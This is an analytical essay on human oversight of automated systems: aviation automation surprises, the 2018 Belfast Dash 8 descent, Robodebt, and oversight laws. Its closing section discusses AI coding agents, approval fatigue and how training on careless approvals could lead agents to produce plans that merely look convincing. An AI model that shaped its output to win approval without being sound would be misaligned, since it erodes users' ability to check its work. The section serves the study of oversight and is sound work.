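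Pilots could name several causes for the same event. They cited a system malfunction in 63% of cases, a wrong manual input in 24% and poor knowledge of the aircraft's systems in 19%. De Boer and Dekker doubt that so many systems malfunctioned, because certification requires them to be very reliable. They think most of these pilots had seen a working system follow rules the pilots did not understand. That is plausible, but the researchers did not check any of the events against maintenance records.

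In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) found 234 surprises among 558 automation-related reports from 2012 in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), an American scheme that collects voluntary reports from pilots and others. More than half occurred during arrival and approach, and only 13% in cruise. Trippe and Mauro identified the trigger in 213 cases, and in 66% of these it was a pilot action. But about half of those pilots were trying to follow an air traffic control instruction, and another fifth were dealing with an equipment problem.

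The two studies differ on who noticed the problem. In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they noticed it themselves, and none credited air traffic control. In the American reports, controllers noticed at least as early as the pilots in 20% of cases and were the first to notice 63% of the deviations from course.

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) combined more kinds of evidence. The working group included regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, among them Woods and Sarter. It reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 ASRS reports that involved the systems controlling an aircraft's path, and found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents. It also cited a Boeing survey in which 61% of pilots reported repeated difficulty with the flight management computer during their first six months on their current aircraft type.

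### Why voluntary reports give no true frequency

A surprise enters a voluntary database only if somebody notices it and decides to report it. If N surprises occur, people notice a fraction d of them, and they report a fraction r of those they notice, the expected number of reports is

N × d × r.

Nobody knows d or r, and both vary with the kind of event. Suppose pilots report one in ten course deviations but only one in 200 unexpected mode changes, which they usually correct without anyone else knowing. If the two kinds of event produced equal numbers of reports, mode changes would be 20 times as common. A rise in reports from one year to the next could mean that surprises became more common or that pilots became more willing to report them.

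The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, so pilots have a particular reason to report a deviation that a controller has seen. This may partly explain why controllers noticed so many of the problems in the American sample.

The reports probably cover only a tiny share of all surprises. At the Dutch rate, 50,000 pilots would experience 150,000 surprises a year, or 75,000 separate events if both pilots in a crew always counted the same one. Trippe and Mauro found 234 in a year of reports. The Dutch estimate also has weaknesses, because pilots volunteered for the survey, relied on memory and could not describe surprises they hadn't noticed.

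Trained observers on ordinary flights can produce a true rate, because they also count the flights on which nothing happens. The PARC/CAST group had results from 9,155 observed flights. However, crews may behave differently when watched, and observers cannot see what a pilot intended, which voluntary reports are better at revealing.

### Accidents that "go sour"

Some accidents begin with an event that seems minor. Woods and Sarter describe how a crew and its automation can then turn a recoverable situation into a dangerous one through a series of small misjudgements, omissions and misunderstandings. They call this a "going sour" accident, a term from research on incidents in operating theatres.

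The process tends to reinforce itself. As a situation becomes more unusual or moves faster, people have more to monitor, discuss and decide. If the automation is awkward to use, it also takes the most attention at this point, when they have the least to spare. Such accidents are still rare, because they usually require several weaknesses at once, such as fatigue, unusual conditions and poor coordination between the pilots.

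An investigator looking back can find many points where a small change would have prevented the accident. Woods and Sarter warn that this encourages small repairs, such as moving a display or sending crews a reminder, which leave the system as complicated as before.

Their category of "going sour" accidents is loose, though. One of their tests is whether reviewers ask why nobody put the available information together. Reviewers could ask this after almost any accident with several causes, so the test cannot establish how common the pattern is.

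### How hindsight changes the evidence

Knowing the outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those told the outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

A missed cue can likewise look like much stronger evidence to an investigator than it was to the pilot. Suppose one flight in a million ends in a certain kind of accident, and a cue appears before every such accident but also on one in 200 ordinary flights. An investigator who works backwards from the accidents finds the cue every time. A pilot who sees it in flight has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having that kind of accident, though the pilot should still check if checking takes little effort.

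Hindsight can also protect investigators' own beliefs. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study safety management, observe that major accidents have contradicted accepted ideas about safety, but people then explained the accidents in ways that fitted those ideas.

### Reconstructing an unexpected descent

An investigator can limit the effects of hindsight by reconstructing the event in the order the supervisor experienced it. The timeline should show what the supervisor did, what they could see or hear at each moment, and how the machine processed each input under its rules. The investigator can then look for the earliest point at which the machine's actual state differed from what the supervisor probably expected.

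On 11 January 2018, for example, a Flybe Dash 8 carrying 48 people left Belfast City Airport for Glasgow. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, the aircraft began an unintended descent soon after the crew engaged the autopilot. The table combines the AAIB's account with details from AeroInside's *Flybe DH8D at Belfast on Jan 11th 2018* (2018), Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 217646* and *DH8D, vicinity Belfast City UK, 2018*.

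| Moment | What the crew did or could see | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Before pushback | They selected flight director modes without entering a target altitude | It was left in altitude mode with a target of 0 feet |
| After take-off | The guidance bar did not match the path they were flying, but neither pilot noticed | The flight director followed its active modes |
| 1,350 feet | They engaged the autopilot | The autopilot took 0 feet as its target |
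| The descent | The aircraft lost about 500 feet in 18 seconds, and ground proximity warnings sounded | It descended at up to 4,300 feet per minute |
| 928 feet | The commander, who had disconnected the autopilot, began to climb again | The autopilot was off |
| Second attempt | They engaged the autopilot again, saw the nose drop and selected an airspeed mode | The new mode replaced altitude mode, and the aircraft climbed to 3,000 feet |

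At the highest rate of descent, the remaining 928 feet would have lasted about 13 seconds.

The table shows that the mismatch began before the aircraft left its stand. An investigator who started with the descent would naturally ask only why the pilots failed to notice it. The crew engaged the autopilot a second time without first changing the mode, and after landing neither pilot was certain why the aircraft had descended. This suggests that they did not understand what the automation was doing, and that a brief lapse of attention does not fully explain the descent.

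The investigation also found that the crew had not followed normal procedures, including checklist procedures. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) note in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that people often cite non-compliance to explain a failure, although departing from a procedure is sometimes safer. To show that the lapse at Belfast mattered, an investigator would have to establish that the omitted steps would have exposed the missing altitude. It would also help to know how often other crews omit the same steps without consequences. The PARC/CAST group studied observers' notes from ordinary flights and found that crews avoided confusion by anticipating what each selection would do. Calling out and cross-checking modes did not fully protect them.

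Other crews' experience can show whether a problem is limited to one crew. The AAIB's *DHC-8-402 Dash 8, G-JECI, 23 December 2008* describes an aircraft that descended below its cleared altitude because the mode that should have captured that altitude was not armed. A ground controller noticed before the crew did. The AAIB's *DHC-8-402 Dash 8, G-JECF, 11 September 2010* describes a crew who were distracted by an equipment failure and did not realise that the same mode had disengaged. These two events and the Belfast one had different triggers, but in all three the crew did not know what the automation was doing about altitude, which is a reason to examine the design and training as well as the Belfast crew.

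An investigator can also ask other pilots to explain the event. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots descriptions of five surprises and analysed 178 pilots' answers. In one scenario, an aircraft kept climbing after the pilot selected a new altitude, because the autopilot had already begun to capture the old one. Only 49% of the pilots who received this scenario gave consistently acceptable explanations. The share was 83% for a missed turn onto the approach path and 21% for a descent in which the flight computer failed to meet altitude limits. Flying experience did not predict who did better. If so few pilots can fully explain a machine's behaviour, an investigator has little reason to treat one crew's confusion as unusual.

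### The dispute over awareness and complacency

Investigators often conclude that a crew "lost situation awareness" or became "complacent". In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that such terms can resemble everyday explanations more than scientific ones. They made three objections, using complacency as their main example: the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, no observation could prove it wrong, and people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to describe.

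Investigators risk giving circular explanations. For example, one might say that the pilots missed the descent because they had lost awareness, when the only evidence of lost awareness is that they missed the descent.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and use them to predict performance. They also argued that these concepts are distinct from performance. A pilot may understand a situation perfectly but lack the time or skill to deal with it, or may get through it by luck without understanding it at all.

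The reply is convincing for experiments, where researchers can measure awareness before a failure or record which instruments people checked. It is less convincing for accident reports, because nobody took such measurements during the flight. The PARC/CAST group found reduced situation awareness in more than half of the accidents it reviewed. But it took its findings from the original reports without reanalysing the evidence, so this figure partly reflects how often investigators favoured that explanation.

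De Boer and Dekker tried to test the idea of complacency with their survey. They compared Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which emphasises excess trust and misplaced attention, with a "sensemaking" account, in which people keep fitting what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch is too large. They concluded that sensemaking fitted better because 59% of pilots reported no loss of trust after the surprise, most had noticed it without help, and relatively few blamed excess trust.

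This evidence is weaker than it looks because pilots could not report surprises they never noticed, which inflates the share who noticed for themselves. The percentages for causes also seem to use different totals. De Boer and Dekker give excess trust as 12%, which is 38 of the 315 causes pilots named, but those 38 are 21% of the 180 surprises. The 63% for malfunctions can only be a share of surprises. If the 19% for poor knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed excess trust slightly more often than poor knowledge.

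Another reply to Dekker, *Broken components versus broken systems*, argues that he implicitly adopted one view of situation awareness, which inevitably led him to question the whole concept. Its subtitle says that "it is systems not people that lose situation awareness". On this view, an investigator would ask how information moved between the pilots and their instruments, as well as what each pilot had in mind.

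Complacency or lost awareness can explain an accident if the investigator has evidence for it beyond the outcome. As in experiments on complacency, the investigator needs a standard for checking and a record of what the supervisor did check, such as video or voice recordings. The investigator also has to rule out other explanations, such as that the supervisor looked but misread the display, or understood the problem but had no time to act. Finally, the explanation should predict how similar supervisors would behave in other conditions, such as with a machine they know to be less reliable.

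The video of the Uber operator at Tempe was evidence of inattention, but not of excess trust. Saying that the Belfast crew lost awareness adds little to the fact that neither pilot noticed the descent. Testing other Dash 8 crews in a simulator with no target altitude set would be more informative, especially if half the crews had a display that clearly marked the target of 0 feet.

### Blaming the operator or the designer

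Accident analyses commonly find that human performance contributed to 70% to 75% of aviation accidents. Woods and Sarter note that some people take this as a reason to retrain operators, write more procedures or remove people. They see these accidents, like mode errors, as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, and don't blame either side alone.

"Coordination breakdown" can also explain little unless the investigator says what information failed to pass between the crew and the automation. At Belfast, the crew intended to climb to 3,000 feet, but the automation never received that altitude as a target, and the crew did not register that the automation's target was 0 feet. The first failure suggests a better check before departure, and the second suggests a better display or a rule that rejects such a target.

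In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained why the operator may still be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system's reputation and its makers. Flight 447 was one of her examples.

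The idea fits some cases better than others. Blaming only the crew of Lion Air flight 610 would overlook the decision to leave MCAS out of their manual. The Tempe operator had more control, since she could probably have braked in time if she had been watching. But Uber's choices also contributed to the crash, and prosecutors charged only the operator. A fair assessment would depend on what each party knew, what it could have changed and how difficult the change would have been. Even when an operator is at fault, others may share the blame or be better placed to prevent the next accident.

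Blame also affects how much investigators can learn. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group had trouble obtaining airlines' voluntary safety reports after such reports featured in a civil lawsuit over an accident. Manufacturers told the group that fear of liability sometimes discouraged them from sharing information about design weaknesses. They also said they sometimes held back improvements because a change might look like admitting the product was defective.

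## Requiring human oversight by law

Governments sometimes respond to failures of automated systems with laws requiring human oversight. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test for such laws because the computer applied its rule as intended, the rule itself was unlawful, and officials had warned of this before the scheme began.

### The Robodebt scheme

Australian welfare benefits depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight, but employers report earnings to the tax office as totals that may cover a whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used these totals to claim back benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their income. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined what had gone wrong. Its overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes a process with four steps:

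1. The computer compared the income that employers had reported with the income the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's total, the computer divided that total evenly among the fortnights it covered.
4. Where the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the computer recorded an overpayment and raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

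In an invented example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing, correctly reports this and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the computer spreads over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce it by A$450. The computer therefore calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights in which she received the benefit, or A$5,850, and the penalty raises this to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

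The department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but before Robodebt a difference only led to a review. Compliance officers checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details of each payment. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Department staff also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

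This was a form of management by exception, but it relied on recipients to object, and they might not know there was anything to object to. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and people who confirmed a correct annual total got no warning that the computer would average it.

The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system.

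IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Restoring human review would not have been enough, because a reviewer who has to apply an unlawful rule will also produce unlawful debts, though more slowly. In an early version of the scheme, staff handled the cases manually but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied.

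### Why objections did not stop it

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many other objections by public servants. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists".

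The people who saw the problem depended on others to stop the scheme, and those others were often poorly informed or unwilling to act. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the rule for everybody else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

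In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme and reported that its rules reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but found too little admissible evidence for criminal charges. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

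Outside solicitors wrote in a 2018 draft that the law did not permit averaging, but the government never had them finish it. The scheme ended only after two recipients took cases to the Federal Court and after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme had been expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

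The royal commission recommended that the government publish the rules its automated systems follow, consider having a body audit those systems, and give frontline staff better ways to report problems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, in full or in principle. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the resulting reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of schemes like Robodebt.

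### Three kinds of legal duty

Three existing rules on human oversight differ in what they cover and what they require of the person.

| Rule | What it covers | What people must be able to do | Does it cover fixed rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | Intervene at the request of the person affected, who can contest the decision | Yes |
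| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Often not |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Yes |

#### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person affected can ask for human intervention. Because the prohibition covers only fully automated decisions, an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. To counter this, European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a reviewer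 must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers lost significant income as a result, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. Uber argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions, but Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the court found the staff's reviews were only symbolic.

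In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed another way around the law on automated decisions. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. According to the law firm TLT, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had said that in practice a poor score almost always led to a refusal, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

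In both judgments, the court examined what people actually did rather than their place in the procedure. This suggests checking how often reviewers change the computer's result and what information they use when they do. A low rate of changes doesn't prove that the review is symbolic, since the computer may usually be right. But a reviewer who sees only the computer's recommendation is unlikely to correct it.

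#### What Article 14 leaves out

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, although in experiments, warnings alone have done little to prevent it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

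These duties apply only if the system counts as AI. Recital 12, in the Act's introductory text, says the definition should exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Robodebt appears to fit that description. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's account of "a system of business rules", which stayed in place until people changed them.

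The Act classes AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits as high-risk. If an authority used a learned model to estimate fortnightly income, Article 14 would probably apply. If it divided annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, the article probably would not apply, even if the resulting debts were identical. The boundary is not entirely clear, because under recital 12 some systems that draw inferences from encoded human knowledge also count as AI. Courts use recitals to interpret the law, but a recital doesn't create a duty by itself.

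One argument for the exclusion is that people can read fixed rules and challenge them under ordinary administrative law. Robodebt is evidence against relying on that safeguard alone, because officials read the rule correctly in 2014 and the scheme continued until 2019. In Europe, the GDPR would fill part of the gap because it applies to automated decisions whether or not the system learned from data.

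Even systems that clearly fall under Article 14 have more time to comply. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

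#### Judgement over weapons

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander might exercise that judgement beforehand by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target a weapon may operate. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators, displays they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching the weapon on and off.

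The directive classifies weapons by whether they can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so it covers both fixed rules and learned models. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The review does not apply to certain supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. That exemption probably includes batteries like the Patriot units that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without going to Congress.

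### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies. He argued that they assume people can detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes, when research suggests people often cannot. Requiring oversight may then make matters worse by reassuring the public and letting an agency adopt a flawed system while its employees take the blame. This is close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

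In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, because a company can use the phrase without explaining what the person does or whether their involvement has any effect.

Green wants to place the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this case, and the agency could proceed only with approval.

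Green's proposal might have stopped Robodebt. The department expanded the scheme before it had properly evaluated its trials, and the 40% response rate alone would have been a reason to doubt raising debts against people who didn't reply. Public review would also have made it harder to hide the averaging from Cabinet. However, the proposal could delay a useful system while a worse manual process continued without similar scrutiny. A fair version would require comparing the new system with the existing process, and stronger evidence where mistakes would do more harm.

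### What a person is there to do

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price defend a place for people in automated decisions, although they share many of Green's concerns. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023) they warn lawmakers about the "MABA-MABA trap" (named after Fitts's list), the mistake of assuming that a person plus a machine will combine the strengths of both.

Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. People can also keep a service running when the machine fails, slow a process that would otherwise move too fast, explain a decision, take responsibility for it, or treat the person affected with dignity. A law should therefore state which purpose human involvement is meant to serve and require the conditions needed to achieve it.

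A person who listens to a deactivated Uber driver, for example, may be valuable even if their decisions are no more accurate than the computer's. But this doesn't answer Green's objection where a government relies on the person to catch mistakes, because the relevant evidence is then whether the person catches them.

### When oversight improves decisions

Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined more than a hundred experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. As Wilson and colleagues explain, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did worse in tasks that involved making decisions, but better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination also tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

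The accuracy lost to human oversight can grow as models improve, even while decisions get better. A growing loss therefore does not establish what Wilson and colleagues suggest, which is that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose a person alone gets 70% of cases right, an AI system alone gets 90%, and the two together get 85%. Oversight lowers accuracy by five percentage points compared with using the AI alone, but the result is still better than the person's. If the AI improves to 95% and the combination to 88%, the loss grows to seven points even though decisions have improved.

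Later experiments also gave mixed results:

- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.
- Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial of bail decisions in Wisconsin. Showing judges a risk score, which fixed rules calculated, did not make their decisions more accurate. But the judges' decisions were better than those the score would have produced alone.
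- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, with final results in 2026, AI sorted scans for one or two radiologists to read. Women in this group had 1.55 cancers per 1,000 that appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 under the standard two readings. The trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

The bail study is the clearest case of people improving on a machine. Judges may have succeeded because they had information about each defendant that the score left out. Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to detect, because a single rejected application can look reasonable even if the system rejects one group too often. An auditor who compares hundreds of decisions is more likely to find discrimination, or a faulty rule like Robodebt's.

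### What carries over to learned systems

The research on pilots and plant operators mostly concerns machines with fixed rules, but much of it is about people and may also apply to machines that have learned their behaviour from data. AI agents are a current example. These programs, usually built on a language model, carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, and often ask the user to approve particular steps.

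Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this arrangement leads to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand over their work lose the skills they need to check it. This is a version of Bainbridge's argument. Careless approvals may also teach the agent to produce plans that look convincing at a glance, if developers use approval as a sign of success in training.

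Their position paper gives no approval rates. Some of the best data come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. The company reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of permission requests. In another analysis that year, it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

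These figures are limited evidence of how carefully users review requests. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful user might reject all ten, along with 690 harmless requests that were unnecessary or badly timed. A user who rejected 700 at random would catch fewer than one harmful request on average. Both would approve 93% of requests. The rise in interruptions suggests that some experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but it doesn't show whether they catch the serious mistakes.

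Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether users notice. This would measure detection directly, much as airports do when they project false weapons onto X-ray images. They also suggest having users record their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related actions for review, rotating staff and making people practise without the agent. Earlier research on automation supports several of these remedies, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on agents.

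The claim about lost skills has some experimental support. In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for those without, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The trial measured how well people learned something new, so it is not evidence that experts lose skills they already have.

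Findings about attention, trust and practice are the most likely to apply to agents as well, because they depend on what the person is doing and how often the machine fails, though the size of the effects may differ. An agent can explain a plan fluently, which may help a user understand it or persuade them to accept a bad one. Its mistakes may also be harder to anticipate than those of an autopilot that does the same thing every time in a given mode.

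Methods that need a readable table of rules, such as Rushby's search, do not work on a learned model, but they can work on the ordinary software around it. For example, if fixed rules determine which commands an agent may run without approval, a search can check whether any sequence of permitted commands would let the agent delete a protected file.

For the learned part, developers have to rely more on staged failures, records of actual use and limits on what the agent can do. Staged failures are useful for any machine. An update can change a learned system's behaviour in ways nobody wrote down, so developers need to repeat the tests after each significant update, with new participants if they want to measure how people respond to a surprise.
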